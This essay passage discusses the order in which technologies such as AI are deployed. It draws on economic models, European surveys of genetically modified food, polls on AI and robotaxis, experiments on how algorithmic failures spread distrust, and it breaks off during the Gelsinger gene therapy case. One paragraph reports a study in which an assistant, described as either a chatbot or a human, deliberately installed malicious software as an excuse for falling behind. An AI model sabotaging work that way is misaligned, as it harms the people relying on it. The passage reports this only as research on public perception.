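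Acemoglu and Lensman propose a regulatory sandbox, in which sectors whose social damages fall below a chosen limit may adopt freely and the rest must wait until a set date. In the example, a limit of 3 and a date of year 40 would let the hospital start on time and stop the company from jumping ahead. They prove that some sandbox always improves on leaving firms alone when every firm ignores some of the damage it causes and sectors differ only in their damages. Combining a sandbox with a uniform tax is better still.

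This policy is simpler for regulators than setting a separate tax for every sector, because they only have to decide which of two groups each sector belongs in. They could still misclassify sectors, especially if the companies supply most of the information.

The word "sandbox" usually means a supervised setting for trying something out, as it does in the EU's AI Act, whereas the sandbox in the economic model only controls who may adopt and when. The Act uses sandboxes to produce evidence about AI systems, along with real-world testing and reports of serious incidents. ADAPT Centre (2025), a research centre in Ireland, recommended that national authorities run several sandboxes and keep revising them, because one could not resolve all the uncertainties about how AI affects fundamental rights.

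### If only use can teach

In the Acemoglu and Lensman model, society learns at the same rate whether every sector has adopted the technology or none has, so early uses add nothing to what it learns. The least harmful sectors go first because adoption becomes worthwhile for them sooner, and the planner could judge each sector separately and arrive at the same order. The model therefore supports starting with less harmful uses, but not the further claim that early uses help society prepare for later ones.

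Acemoglu and Lensman defend the assumption as a simplification, arguing that people can recognise many misuses of a technology before it is widespread. They also say that learning from early adoption could justify experiments in a few sectors, which they leave to future work.

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) instead assumes that society can discover a technology's harm only by using it. In its two-period model, the chance of discovering the harm equals the share of the economy that has adopted the technology, so waiting without adopting it produces no evidence.

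Learning from early use can justify deploying a technology whose expected value in the first period is negative. Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, with a 35% chance that it also causes a harm of 4 in each. The first period then has an expected value of 1 − 1.4 = −0.4. But full adoption reveals whether the harm exists, and if the government can withdraw the technology, it continues only when the technology is safe. Ignoring discounting, the second period therefore adds 0.65, for a total of 0.25. Learning raises the chance of harm below which adoption is worthwhile from 25% to 40%.

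When adoption is irreversible, the chance to learn moves both optimists and pessimists towards partial adoption. A government that would otherwise have adopted the technology everywhere holds some of it back in case bad news arrives, and a mildly pessimistic government that would otherwise have refused it may allow some use to learn more about it.

The resource economists Fisher and Hanemann had already drawn much the same distinction in *Quasi-Option Value* (1985), between "independent" learning, which does not require the risky action, and "dependent" learning, which does. An oil company can find out whether there is oil off the California coast only by drilling, but a biologist can study a forest plant's medicinal properties without clearing the forest, which might destroy the plant. They thought independent learning was often more relevant to environmental harm. Where learning does depend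 on use, they added, the crucial question is how much use it takes.

The two-year example shows how much depends on the answer. The table applies the example's numbers to a use that nobody can withdraw, and adds the option of a one-tenth-scale trial that can expand in the second year.

| How people learn whether the use is harmful | Wait a year | One-tenth trial | Full start | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
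| Time alone reveals it | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.60 | Wait |
| Any amount of use reveals it | 0 | 0.78 | 0.60 | Trial |
| The chance of revealing it equals the scale of use | 0 | 0.06 | 0.60 | Full start |

If any amount of use reveals the harm, the trial gains 0.1 in the first year. Expanding after a good result adds 0.8, while being left with a tenth of the damage after a bad result subtracts 0.12. In the last row, a one-tenth trial has only a one-in-ten chance of exposing a harmful use. A year without visible harm then lowers the probability of harm only from 20% to 18%, which is still too high to justify expansion. The benefits and dangers are identical in all three rows, so whether to wait, experiment or go ahead differs between them only because of how people learn.

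How much testing can reveal about AI before release probably varies with the harm. Gans argues that laboratory evidence carries over when the process under study works the same way outside the lab, as regulators assume when they test drugs or building materials. This is much less likely when the effects depend on how people respond. For example, a test of whether a chatbot answers exam questions correctly cannot easily show whether students will stop studying or find better ways to learn. OpenAI's early experience with GPT-3 fits this pattern, since the misuse it encountered was different from what it had planned for.

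*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a society that learns about a technology both as it scales up and as time passes, and where nobody can reverse an increase in scale. The company that controls the technology wants to expand it more than society would like, either because others bear some of the harm or because the company would capture an outsized share of the gains. The regulator does not know how the company learns or exactly what it wants. The policy with the best guaranteed result is a speed limit, a cap on scale that the regulator can raise as evidence comes in.

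The regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose itself, given what it knows. A company that is keener than society to expand the technology will usually go up to the cap. If it holds back, it has either seen something worrying or wants to keep its options open, and society benefits from that caution too. The regulator therefore does not need to find out what the company knows or penalise it for staying below the cap. However, the cap limits only the total scale of the technology and does not determine which uses should make up that total.

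Learning through use also strengthens the case for rules that apply after harm appears. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans (2024) finds that such rules, particularly legal liability, do better than advance restrictions in many scenarios. They are harder to defend when the harm is irreversible. Acemoglu and Lensman point out that a tax imposed after a disaster may not be credible, because the firms that can switch back will already have done so and the tax would change nothing.

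None of these models includes several uses that differ in how much they reveal about one another, although the proposal to start with easy uses depends on such differences.

### When success in an easy use proves little

Suppose the government in the two-year example first tries an easier use of the same technology, and it goes well. The harder use had a 20% chance of being harmful. How far that figure should fall depends on how likely the easier use was to go wrong if the harder one is harmful.

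The easy and hard uses may share a weakness, such as a model that invents facts. If that weakness would make the hard use harmful, the easy use might have had an 80% chance of exposing it. A clean record in the easy use then cuts the probability of harm from 20% to about 5%. But if the danger is specific to the hard use, the easy use might have had only a 5% chance of revealing it, and the same clean record cuts the probability only to 19%. The threshold for starting an irreversible use was a one in six chance of harm, or about 17%, so after equally successful pilots the government should go ahead in the first case and wait in the second.

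Some dangers appear only once a system is large or old, or once people have adapted to it. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues that some AI harms cannot be traced to a single component because they arise from interactions, for example between models and markets or between technical safeguards and the incentives of organisations. A small pilot has few such interactions. Koh and Sanguanmoo point out that if a side effect appears only after many people have used a technology for many years, a long trial with a few people and a short trial with many could both miss it. They also note that later information can change the meaning of earlier results, so a pilot that looked reassuring may no longer look that way.

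The proposal to begin with easy uses has a drawback, because the safer the first use is, the less its success usually shows about whether harder uses are dangerous. Governments and companies choose easy uses because little is likely to go wrong with them, so everyone would expect those uses to go well even if the harder ones were dangerous.

The most informative first use would fail in the same way as the later uses but do little damage. A welfare agency could run a fraud detector for a year without stopping any payments. Caseworkers would investigate the claims it flagged, along with a random sample of those it passed, and count the detector's mistakes. This would reveal much more about automated fraud decisions than a successful appointment-booking system could, and no family would miss its rent because of an error. The trial would still not show how carefully caseworkers would check the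 system's decisions after relying on it for several years.

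## Whether useful early applications win public acceptance

An easy first use that teaches little about harder ones may still be worthwhile if it makes people more willing to accept them. Supporters of starting with useful, uncontroversial applications expect people to tolerate a use's risks when they see that it does some good. If the use goes well, supporters expect people to begin trusting the companies and regulators in charge, and then to extend that trust to the next use.

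Any of these steps could fail. Someone may welcome a medicine but still distrust its manufacturer, or trust the manufacturer's medicines but refuse to eat its tomatoes. Genetic engineering is the best test because few people opposed its early use to make a medicine, but many Europeans later rejected genetically engineered crops. Pollsters also questioned Europeans about the technology six times between 1991 and 2005 for the EU's Eurobarometer surveys.

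### Insulin and the first modified crops

In 1982 American regulators approved human insulin made by genetically engineered bacteria, which gave people with diabetes an alternative to insulin from pigs and cattle. Brian Wynne, a British professor of science studies who depends on insulin himself, recalled that it was controversial only briefly because people could see its benefits (*Brian Wynne*, an interview on the EU research website CORDIS). He also counted it as an advantage that the bacteria, unlike crops, can be kept inside a laboratory. This containment may partly explain why people accepted the insulin so easily.

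West Germany was an exception. The chemical company Hoechst wanted to make insulin with engineered bacteria, and opponents led by the Green Party warned that the bacteria might escape. Some activists compared genetic engineering to Nazi eugenics. Kellogg Insight's *The Fall of German Biotech* recounts how the Greens entered the state government of Hesse in 1985 and held up Hoechst's building permits. In 1989 a court in Hesse halted construction of the company's test plant after a group of citizens sued. The court ruled that nobody could build such plants until parliament specifically allowed them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *W. German Gene Plant Blocked*. The plant met years of opposition despite insulin's plain medical benefit, although the court case was about making insulin, not about patients using it.

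The first large wave of modified crops followed in the mid-1990s and offered shoppers very little. Rowe and Watermeyer, in *A review of research on public attitudes to Genetically Modified foods*, describe these products as benefiting producers more clearly than consumers. Approval costs were part of the reason. In *GABA-enriched tomato is first CRISPR-edited food to enter market* (Waltz, 2021), James Giovannoni, a plant biologist at the US Department of Agriculture, says these costs left very few traits worth engineering in a crop like the tomato. Companies concentrated instead on soybeans, maize, canola and cotton, with traits that made farming easier and more profitable. Rules meant to control the technology's risks therefore helped steer its early food uses towards those that consumers had least reason to want.

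One company, Calgene of California, did try to begin with consumers. In 1994 it launched the Flavr Savr, a tomato modified to soften more slowly so that it could ripen on the plant and taste better. Demand was strong, but growing and distributing the tomatoes cost so much that Calgene never made a profit on them, and it stopped selling them after a couple of years.

### Benefit and risk in the European surveys

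Gaskell (2000), in *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union*, reports on the 1999 Eurobarometer, which surveyed 16,082 people in the 15 countries then in the EU. They judged whether each of seven applications of biotechnology was useful, risky and morally acceptable, and whether it should be encouraged. On average they favoured genetic testing, medicines from engineered bacteria and bacteria that clean up oil spills. They were neutral about genetically modified crops and opposed to genetically modified food. The less useful an application seemed, the riskier and less acceptable people tended to find it.

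Gaskell also compared opinion in 1996 and 1999 among what he called the "decided public". These were people who answered all four questions and whose answers fit one of three common patterns: outright support, support despite some risk, or opposition.

| Use | Opponents in 1996 | Opponents in 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic testing | 7% | 8% |
| Medicines | 9% | 13% |
| Modified crops | 21% | 34% |
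| Modified food | 39% | 53% |

These percentages make opinion look more settled than it was. The 53% who opposed modified food in 1999 were only 24% of everyone surveyed, because the percentages exclude more than half of respondents, who left at least one question unanswered or gave an unusual combination of answers.

Many scientists and officials thought the public was exaggerating the risks of modified food and tried to reassure people. In *GM foods and the misperception of risk perception*, Gaskell, Allum and colleagues (2004) used the same survey to test whether people instead rejected modified food because they saw no point in it. They sorted respondents by whether they agreed that modified food would benefit many people and whether they thought it posed a risk to future generations. The table covers the 4,524 people who took a side on both questions.

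| What people saw in modified food | Share of respondents | Would encourage it |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit and no risk | 14% | 81% |
| Benefit and risk | 18% | 52% |
| Neither | 6% | 27% |
| Risk and no benefit | 62% | 17% |

Among people who saw a risk in modified food, those who also saw a benefit were 35 percentage points more likely to want it encouraged. Among people who saw no benefit, those who believed it was safe were only 10 points more likely to want it encouraged. A government that convinced the largest group only that modified food was harmless could therefore expect to win over few of them.

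A regression analysis gave a similar result. The gap in support between the most and least worried was more than twice as large among people who strongly believed in the benefits as among those who saw none. This pattern remained after Gaskell and colleagues controlled for trust, scientific knowledge, education, gender and general optimism about technology. They tentatively suggest that many people first ask whether an innovation is useful and stop thinking about it if the answer is no. They compare modified food with mobile phones, which spread quickly because people found them useful, despite widely publicised fears of brain damage.

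These figures support the first step of the chain, from benefit to tolerance of risk, but they show only a correlation. Each person was interviewed once, so the data cannot show which belief came first. Someone who dislikes modified food for another reason may deny that it has benefits, and psychologists have found that feelings about a technology often shape beliefs about it. In the same data, those who saw risk but no benefit were also less likely to think that government, industry and shops were doing a good job, and they expected less from technology in general. If they already distrusted the food industry, they had little reason to believe its promises. Trust would then be a cause of perceived benefit, the reverse of the order the chain assumes.

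Perceived benefit and risk together accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in support. In an earlier analysis of all seven uses, moral acceptability predicted support about as strongly as usefulness did, and both were better predictors than risk.

### What people meant by benefit

Surveys can measure how many people see no benefit, but they cannot easily show what those people would consider a benefit. *Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe* (Marris, Wynne and colleagues, 2001) reports on 55 focus groups that the EU-funded PABE project held with ordinary citizens in Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain in 1998 and 1999. In interviews, the researchers also asked scientists, officials, companies and campaigners what they thought the public believed, and listed ten of these assumptions about the public as myths.

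One of the ten views that Marris and colleagues examined was that consumers accept medical uses of genetic modification but refuse its use in food. They agreed that people viewed medical uses more favourably, but rejected the usual explanation that people approve of whatever benefits them personally. Participants asked whether society needed a product and whether it would benefit deserving people, such as patients or poor farmers. One participant said, in a deliberate caricature, that if tomatoes faced extinction it would be worth trying to modify them.

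Participants also thought that medicine handled risk better. Only patients take on a drug's risks, usually for a limited time, and they are the ones who may benefit. A doctor explains the possible side effects, and a patient who feels worse can stop. Participants believed that companies test drugs in stages and that someone monitors drugs for harm after they go on sale. With modified food, everyone was exposed several times a day, mostly without knowing it, and participants doubted that anyone could trace an illness back to its cause. They knew this view of medicine was flattering and brought up the thalidomide disaster themselves.

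Participants thought pest resistance was a worthier aim than slower ripening, better taste or extra vitamins, even though pest resistance benefits farmers and the other traits benefit consumers. They doubted that pest-resistant crops would reduce pesticide use, but they approved of the goal. This suggests that a benefit to shoppers may not be enough to win acceptance.

Focus groups cannot show how common a view is, and Marris and colleagues did not test their account of medicine with groups devoted to it. They suggested that people might reject some medical uses, notably crops that produce new drugs, because participants assumed that such plants would eventually enter the food supply. The 2005 Eurobarometer survey asked a much larger sample a similar question. *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2005* (Gaskell, Allansdottir and colleagues, 2006) reports that about six in ten approved of growing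 drugs in plants if the practice was tightly regulated, and that supporters outnumbered opponents everywhere except Austria. The suggestion that people might reject these crops looks too pessimistic, although the condition about regulation fits what the focus groups had asked for.

### Mad cow disease, labels and company control

Modified food reached Europe amid food scares. In March 1996 the British government admitted that BSE, or mad cow disease, had probably passed from cattle to people, after years of assurances that beef was safe. Gaskell thought this and other scares might explain why Europeans were more hostile to modified food than to modified crops.

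The focus groups complicate that explanation. Participants often mentioned BSE, but they saw it, like asbestos and pesticides, as an example of how authorities normally behave. They did not describe an earlier time when they had trusted regulators. Official statements that there was no evidence of harm annoyed them most, because nobody could yet know the long-term effects. They expected uncertainty and wanted officials to admit it.

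The lack of labels added to the grievance. When the American company Monsanto's modified soya came to Europe, suppliers mixed it with ordinary soya, and it went into so many everyday foods that shoppers could not avoid it. After British supermarkets began withdrawing modified ingredients, people told Gaskell's team that they had been eating unsafe things for years without their knowledge. The supermarkets had acted mainly to protect their competitive position, but shoppers took the withdrawal as confirmation of their fears. Missing labels cannot fully explain the European reaction, because American shops did not have to label modified food either, yet 69% of Americans in the 1999 survey called it useful, compared with 46% of Europeans.

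People also objected to who controlled the technology. Focus group participants thought biotechnology companies would take the profits while consumers and the environment bore the risks, and they dismissed the promise to feed the world as a marketing ploy. Wynne similarly objects to patents, which he thinks kept the technology in private hands and may have held back more useful applications.

Some of the decline in public opinion began before modified foods were on sale. Gaskell and colleagues track an optimism index, which is the percentage of people who expect biotechnology to improve life minus the percentage who expect it to worsen life, among those with an opinion. In Germany the index fell from 42 in 1991 to 17 in 1993, and no country approved a modified food for sale until 1994. Unlabelled soya therefore cannot have caused that fall, though it may have worsened opinion afterwards.

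### Whether medicine helped food

The 1996 and 1999 surveys show little sign that more than a decade of successful insulin led people to trust modified food. Nearly everyone with an opinion supported the medicines, but opposition to the food was already at 39% and rising. Because people judged the two uses separately, the growing hostility to food raised opposition to medicines by only four points.

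One reason may be that most people did not notice insulin's success. Marris and colleagues found that few participants knew that medicines from modified organisms were on sale unless they or someone close to them had diabetes. Quiet acceptance may spare a company a dispute, but it leaves most of the public with no good experience of the technology to give them confidence in the next use.

By 2005, conditions for a transfer of trust had improved. The survey that year covered about 25,000 people across the EU's 25 countries. The share who expected biotechnology to improve their lives had fallen from 50% in 1991 to 41% in 1999, but recovered to 52% in 2005. Trust in industry and its scientists had also risen substantially since 1999. Gaskell and colleagues wondered whether breakthroughs in medical research had caused the recovery.

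Yet 58% of the decided public opposed modified food, more than in 1999. Of those who had decided about gene therapy, which treats disease by altering a patient's genes, 80% were in favour, even though Europeans on average considered it risky. So medicine may have improved the reputation of biotechnology as a whole without increasing support for modified food. The comparison with 1999 is imperfect because ten countries had since joined the EU, but support for modified food also fell between 2002 and 2005 in most of the older members, including Britain, where it went from 63% to 48% of the decided public.

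Countries that liked one new technology tended to like others, and people who were optimistic about one were usually optimistic about the rest. A transfer of trust from one use to another would produce this pattern, but so would some people and countries being keener on technology in general. Changes over time are a better test of whether trust transfers, and in those years opinions of medical and food uses diverged.

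### Two tomatoes with something for the shopper

Britain's first genetically modified food was a much better advertisement for the technology than soya. In February 1996 the company Zeneca began selling purée made from tomatoes modified to soften more slowly, which reduced waste and made the paste thicker. Sainsbury's press release *Genetically Modified Tomato Puree* (1996) announced that the tins were on sale in 100 supermarkets, and its rival Safeway also stocked them. Each tin was prominently labelled, a leaflet explained the modification, and shoppers could buy ordinary purée instead.

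The genetically modified tomato purée sold well, with 1.6 million tins bought by July 1998, according to *A puree genius at his work* (Goddard, 1998). It cost 29p for 170 grams, the same price as 142 grams of ordinary purée, so buyers got about 20% more for their money. It had half of the purée market at the two chains, according to The Independent's *Experts approve genetically altered tomatoes*. Don Grierson, the biologist whose research led to the product, thought the label was the key to its success, and predicted that almost all plant foods would be genetically modified within 10 to 15 years.

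Sales of the purée fell sharply in the autumn of 1998. Early in 1999, under commercial pressure from public concern about modified food in general, Sainsbury's announced that it would withdraw the purée, and the last stocks were gone by July, according to an editor's note to Chemistry World's *Zeneca brought puree from genetically modified tomatoes onto UK supermarket shelves* (1996).

The purée is about as close as genetic engineering came to the proposed plan. It was useful, optional, openly labelled and first in its market. Many shoppers accepted it, but over the same three years support for modified food fell from 67% to 47% among Britons who had made up their minds. The goodwill did not extend to soya, and it was not enough to keep the purée on sale. Arguably the trial was too short, since unlabelled soya followed within months and left little time for confidence to grow. A better sequence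 would have required someone to hold back the soya, which Zeneca had no power to do.

The case also shows that opinion surveys may be a poor guide to what people buy. Europeans in 2005 said that a lower price was not a convincing reason to buy modified food, and they were more persuaded by better health or less pesticide. Yet the purée's most obvious attraction was its price. But a fairly small number of regular customers could have bought the 1.6 million tins, and those who did buy them did not necessarily approve of the technology.

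A more recent test began in Japan in September 2021, when Sanatech Seed, a spinoff of the University of Tsukuba, started selling a tomato edited with CRISPR, a tool for making precise changes to genes. The tomato contains four to five times the usual amount of GABA, a compound that many Japanese people take to relax or lower their blood pressure. The company chose GABA as its first target because more than 400 foods and drinks enriched with it were already on sale in Japan.

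Sanatech tried to win public support before it sold any tomatoes. In May 2021 it sent free seedlings to about 4,200 home gardeners who had asked for them. It then set up a website where they could exchange tips, and ran a contest to grow the fruit with the most GABA. Cathie Martin, a British plant scientist, told Waltz that this was a smart way to give people a feeling of ownership. The giveaway was less useful as a measure of public opinion, because everyone who took part had volunteered.

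The health benefit was doubtful. A review published in 2020 found limited evidence that swallowing GABA relieves stress, and Sanatech had not tested whether its tomato lowered blood pressure any more than an ordinary one. The company was careful to advertise the effects of GABA in general rather than those of the tomato. A first use can evidently attract customers with a benefit they already believe in, whether or not it is real. But those customers could lose confidence if a good trial found no effect.

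Other approvals followed. Japan cleared two edited fish in October 2021, and Singapore's food agency listed the tomato in its *List of genome edited (GEd) crops that have completed Pathway A* (2025). Canada decided that the tomato did not count as a novel food, according to ISAAA's *Canada Clears Gene-Edited High-GABA Tomato as Safe Non-Novel Food* (2026). These decisions show that regulators became more comfortable with the products or that their rules already allowed them, but they are weak evidence of public acceptance.

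Waltz suggests that the name helped, since sellers call such foods "genome-edited" rather than "genetically modified". Names do affect survey answers. In the 2005 Eurobarometer, eight percentage points more people expected "biotechnology" to improve their lives than expected the same of "genetic engineering". But Rowe and Watermeyer found no evidence that people understand editing to be different from older methods, and concluded that people care far more about a product's purpose than about the technique. They also found that perceived benefit is one of the most consistent predictors of acceptance. Most of the research behind that finding is correlational, and much of it asks people about products they have never seen.

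### What familiarity has done for AI

AI chatbots should be a better test than insulin of whether experience of a useful technology makes people more favourable to it, because chatbots are much better known. In the United States, experience has not had that effect overall. By 2025 about a third of adults had used ChatGPT, roughly double the share two years earlier, according to the Pew Research Center's *34% of U.S. adults have used ChatGPT, about double the share in 2023* (2025). Pew has also asked repeatedly whether people feel more concerned or more excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The share who were more concerned rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023 and was still 50% in 2025, according to *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025).

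Public opinion of AI was no more favorable in 2026. AP-NORC found that 64% of American adults, including majorities of both main parties, thought AI was developing too fast, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, October 2026). Our World in Data compared five surveys and found more negative than positive answers in every one (*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, November 2026). In one of them, a September poll, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

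Concern about AI rose most between 2022 and 2023, when chatbots became famous, but news coverage and expert warnings increased at the same time, so the rise doesn't show that using AI makes people dislike it. People who choose to use a chatbot also differ from those who don't, so comparing the two groups doesn't isolate the effect of use. Use might make each user slightly more favourable while the news makes everyone more worried, and the national average would hide the first effect. Answers also depend on the question, because a person can without contradiction enjoy using a chatbot to plan meals, think that companies are moving too quickly and fear what a much more powerful system might do. Europeans similarly distinguished between medicines and food.

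An experiment can avoid some of these problems by randomly assigning who encounters the technology. In February 2023 researchers recruited American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and asked them about using algorithms in public decisions such as granting parole or allocating food stamps. The workers could then ask for a task that paid $3 instead of $1. Some were told that an algorithm had decided whether they got it, and others that a member of staff had. The outcome was random, and everyone in fact did the same work, rating short comments by experts. Some workers rated comments about the effects of AI, and the rest rated comments about fashion.

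Several days later, about 1,500 of the workers answered another survey, apparently for a different employer. Neither having an algorithm as a boss nor the algorithm's decision for or against them had made a detectable difference to their views on AI in government. They had noticed the algorithm, since the workers it assigned were less satisfied and put in less effort. Reading mostly positive comments about AI did raise support slightly.

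This is direct evidence that attitudes toward one use do not automatically transfer to another. The workers did not judge an algorithm that decides on parole by one that hands out small jobs, and had no obvious reason to. But the encounter lasted only minutes, and few of them had heard of ChatGPT at the time. Years of relying on a good AI doctor might have a larger effect.

### Driverless cars in San Francisco

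Public opinion of a single AI use can improve a great deal where people see it every day. GrowSF, a local political group, polled San Francisco voters about allowing robotaxis in the city. Support rose from 44% in September 2023 to 67% in July 2025, as driverless taxis became common on the city's streets. Attitudes changed much less nationally. The motoring association AAA found that 68% of American drivers were afraid to ride in a self-driving car in 2023, and 61% in 2025.

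The contrast suggests that familiarity helped, but the two polls asked different questions, and supporting a robotaxi service is easier than riding in one. Cruise, one of San Francisco's two main robotaxi companies, also lost its permit after an accident in October 2023 and never resumed carrying passengers there. Voters in 2025 were therefore mostly judging its competitor, Waymo, and some of the increase in support may reflect a better operator.

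Whatever caused the improvement, it seems to have been limited to opinions of the cars. Americans were about as concerned about AI in 2025 as in 2023, although a change of opinion in one city would barely affect a national average. A lottery for free rides would test this more convincingly. Researchers could offer rides to randomly chosen residents, then ask both winners and losers what they thought of driverless taxis, the company, and AI in hospitals or welfare offices. If the two groups differed only on the taxis, the rides would have won acceptance for the taxis but not for the company or other uses of AI.

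## How a failure in one use affects the others

Success in one use of a technology seems to do little for its other uses, but failure may affect them more. When a use fails, it harms some people directly, and others may then lose uses that had nothing wrong with them. For example, patients turn down a related treatment, investors move their money elsewhere, and regulators write rules for every company because one was careless.

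These indirect losses are probably largest early on. A technology with one working use and a dozen planned ones has more to lose from a scandal than a mature technology, and few successes to weigh against the failure. But wariness about the other uses is sensible if they share the defect that caused the failure.

### One bad algorithm

Michigan once used an automated system that wrongly accused tens of thousands of residents of fraud. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) examined whether people hold such a failure against other algorithms more than they hold a person's failure against other people. It reports 13 preregistered studies, mostly about welfare benefits, with 3,724 participants.

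In one of the studies, 502 Americans read that Michigan had used either an algorithm or a person to calculate unemployment benefits, and that most of the calculations were wrong. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely an algorithm (or a person) doing the same job in Arkansas was to miscalculate. The average was 5.44 for the algorithm and 4.77 for the person, a moderate gap of a little over half a standard deviation. In three other studies that used real news stories, the gap was about a third of a standard deviation, and it was no smaller among people who worked or had trained in technology.

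Longoni and colleagues attribute the gap to participants seeing algorithms as much more alike than people are, a difference that statistically accounted for about 70% of the gap. In a further study testing this explanation, some of the 403 participants read that states buy their algorithms from different contractors and that the algorithms have very little in common. Their average rating for the Arkansas algorithm was 4.64, close to the rating for a person, compared with 5.28 among those who did not read this.

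Human oversight also removed the effect. When the second state's algorithm only assisted an official who made the final decision, participants rated a mistake as no more likely than when a person did the whole job.

All of the studies compared a failed algorithm with a failed person, and none included a control group that read about no failure. Some of the gap could therefore reflect a general belief that algorithms are worse at this work. The study about contractors counts against that explanation, because a general dislike of algorithms should have persisted after people learned that algorithms differ from one another.

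Both remedies also depend on how the systems are built and overseen. Longoni and colleagues thought government systems were unlikely to resemble each other, because agencies hire different contractors or build their own. But if two agencies build on the same company's general-purpose model, a failure in Michigan's system is evidence that Arkansas's could fail too. And a human overseer who approves whatever the algorithm recommends may reassure claimants without protecting them.

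After an algorithm fails in one use, people can miss out on money they are entitled to in another. Parents who read about an algorithm's failure said they would be less likely to apply for family benefits from a state that used an algorithm than parents who read the same story about a person's failure. The difference was about one point on a seven-point scale. Expecting another error explained less than a third of the difference, so much of it may be reluctance to have an algorithm assess one's family.

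*Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, each in a different setting, in which people again generalised AI errors more widely than comparable human errors. Its explanation differs from the earlier one. People apparently did this because they thought AI was inflexible and could not learn from its mistakes. The two explanations are compatible, but this one is a bigger problem for a developer who plans to start small and correct mistakes along the way, because the developer will get little credit for fixing an AI system if the public thinks it cannot improve.

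In an experiment reported in *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024), about 720 Americans read about an assistant at work who either followed procedure or deliberately installed malicious software as an excuse for falling behind. The misconduct worsened opinions of assistants in general by a similar amount whether the assistant was a chatbot or a human. A second experiment gave the assistant a name and asked about all AIs or all humans, and here the misconduct worsened opinions of AIs in general but not of humans in general. People seem willing to condemn a narrow group of either kind for one member's behaviour, but to judge AIs more harshly than humans when the group is very broad. This matters for deployment order because "AI" is a very broad group, so a failure in one use could worsen opinions of AI in the others.

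People's opinions of an AI also carry over from one task to another. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people work with a simulated assistant on three tasks in random order. The assistant was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures. People who rated its accuracy 10 points higher at the end of one task expected it to be about 3 points more accurate at the start of the next. If a first use lowered people's estimates by 30 points, they would therefore expect the second use to be about 9 points less accurate before trying it.

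This carry-over makes a failed first use a moderate handicap for the next one, while a good first use gives it a small head start. Recovery is slow, however, because within each task people adjusted their estimates in the right direction but only about half as far as the evidence warranted. Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. This seems too strict for a real system, whose weaknesses may well affect several tasks.

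### Mistakes no person would make

Failing at an easy task damages trust more than failing at a hard one. Someone who cannot add 7 and 5 probably cannot do calculus either, but someone who fails at calculus may still be good at arithmetic. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) argue in *Human Learning about AI* that people apply the same reasoning to AI, even though tasks that are hard for people may be easy for AI, and vice versa.

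To illustrate the effect on a first use with invented numbers, suppose people think a system is equally likely to be good or bad and judge it by a single attempt at a task.

| Task | Success rate of a good system | Success rate of a bad system | Belief that it is good after a success | Belief that it is good after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | 99% | 80% | 55% | 5% |
| Hard for people | 60% | 20% | 75% | 33% |

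Success at the easy task barely improves the system's reputation, while failure nearly destroys it. At the hard task, success helps its reputation more and failure damages it less. These inferences would be correct if the success rates people assume were correct, but people base those rates on their experience of other people.

Dreyfuss and Raux studied how people predict AI performance, using 414 problems from international school maths tests. ChatGPT, in a 2023 version much weaker than current models, solved 82% of them, compared with 67% for the average adult who tried them. Its success on a problem was unrelated to how many people got that problem wrong. Yet 911 participants who predicted its performance expected it to do worse on the problems that people found harder. Their predictions fell with difficulty about half as steeply as another group's predictions of a human's performance.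 Participants also lowered their expectations more after seeing ChatGPT fail an easy problem than a hard one, and raised them more after seeing it solve a hard problem than an easy one.

The same habit can also make people over-optimistic. In another experiment, 117 people repeatedly assigned maths problems to a human or an AI and saw how each did. The AI did much better on hard problems (66% against 23%), but humans did better on easy ones (78% against 66%). After 60 rounds, 34% of those who had worked with a human-like AI chose it for everything, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a nameless "black box". Success in a first use may therefore lead buyers to extend a system to simpler work that people do better, and an embarrassing failure may follow.

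A field experiment studied real mistakes by Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions but sometimes answers the wrong one. Asked which car seat to buy, for instance, a chatbot might explain where in the car to install one, or it might recommend a brand of baby food. Both answers are useless, but a person would be more likely to make the first mistake. About 900 current or expectant parents saw real errors of one type or the other, which other parents had rated equally useless. Afterwards, 49% of those who saw the more reasonable errors chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39% of those who saw the stranger ones. The first group was also more likely to actually use the chatbot, at 3.3% versus 1.3%, but those percentages represent only about 15 and 6 people.

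Another experiment did not find this pattern. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues had 577 people use an AI to produce diagrams, with errors in 10%, 30% or 50% of its output. More errors led to less use, but errors on easier diagrams did not reduce use significantly more than errors on harder ones. Perhaps people who can see how often a tool works care less about which jobs it gets wrong. If so, mistakes on easy tasks may have the most effect on people who hear about a system without using it, who are most of the public when a use is new.

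The advice to start with an easy use has a drawback. An easy use usually goes well, but success earns little credit and failure looks ridiculous. A developer should consider how the likely errors would look to an outsider, as well as how often they will occur and how much harm they will do. A scan reader might impress people by finding a tumour that two radiologists had missed, but it would alarm them if it missed one that any student could see, even if it missed fewer cancers overall than the radiologists. Having a radiologist also read every scan would catch most of these obvious errors before they reached patients or the press.

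### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

Experiments measure opinions over minutes or days. Gene therapy shows what a failure can do to a whole field over two decades.

Jesse Gelsinger was an 18-year-old with ornithine transcarbamylase (OTC) deficiency, a genetic disorder in which the liver cannot clear ammonia from the blood. The severe form often kills baby boys within weeks of birth. Gelsinger had a mild form, which he controlled with a low-protein diet and dozens of pills a day. In September 1999 he joined a trial at the University of Pennsylvania, where doctors infused a modified cold virus carrying a working OTC gene into the artery that feeds the liver. He was the eighteenth participant and received the highest dose. His immune system reacted severely, his organs failed, and he died four days after the infusion.

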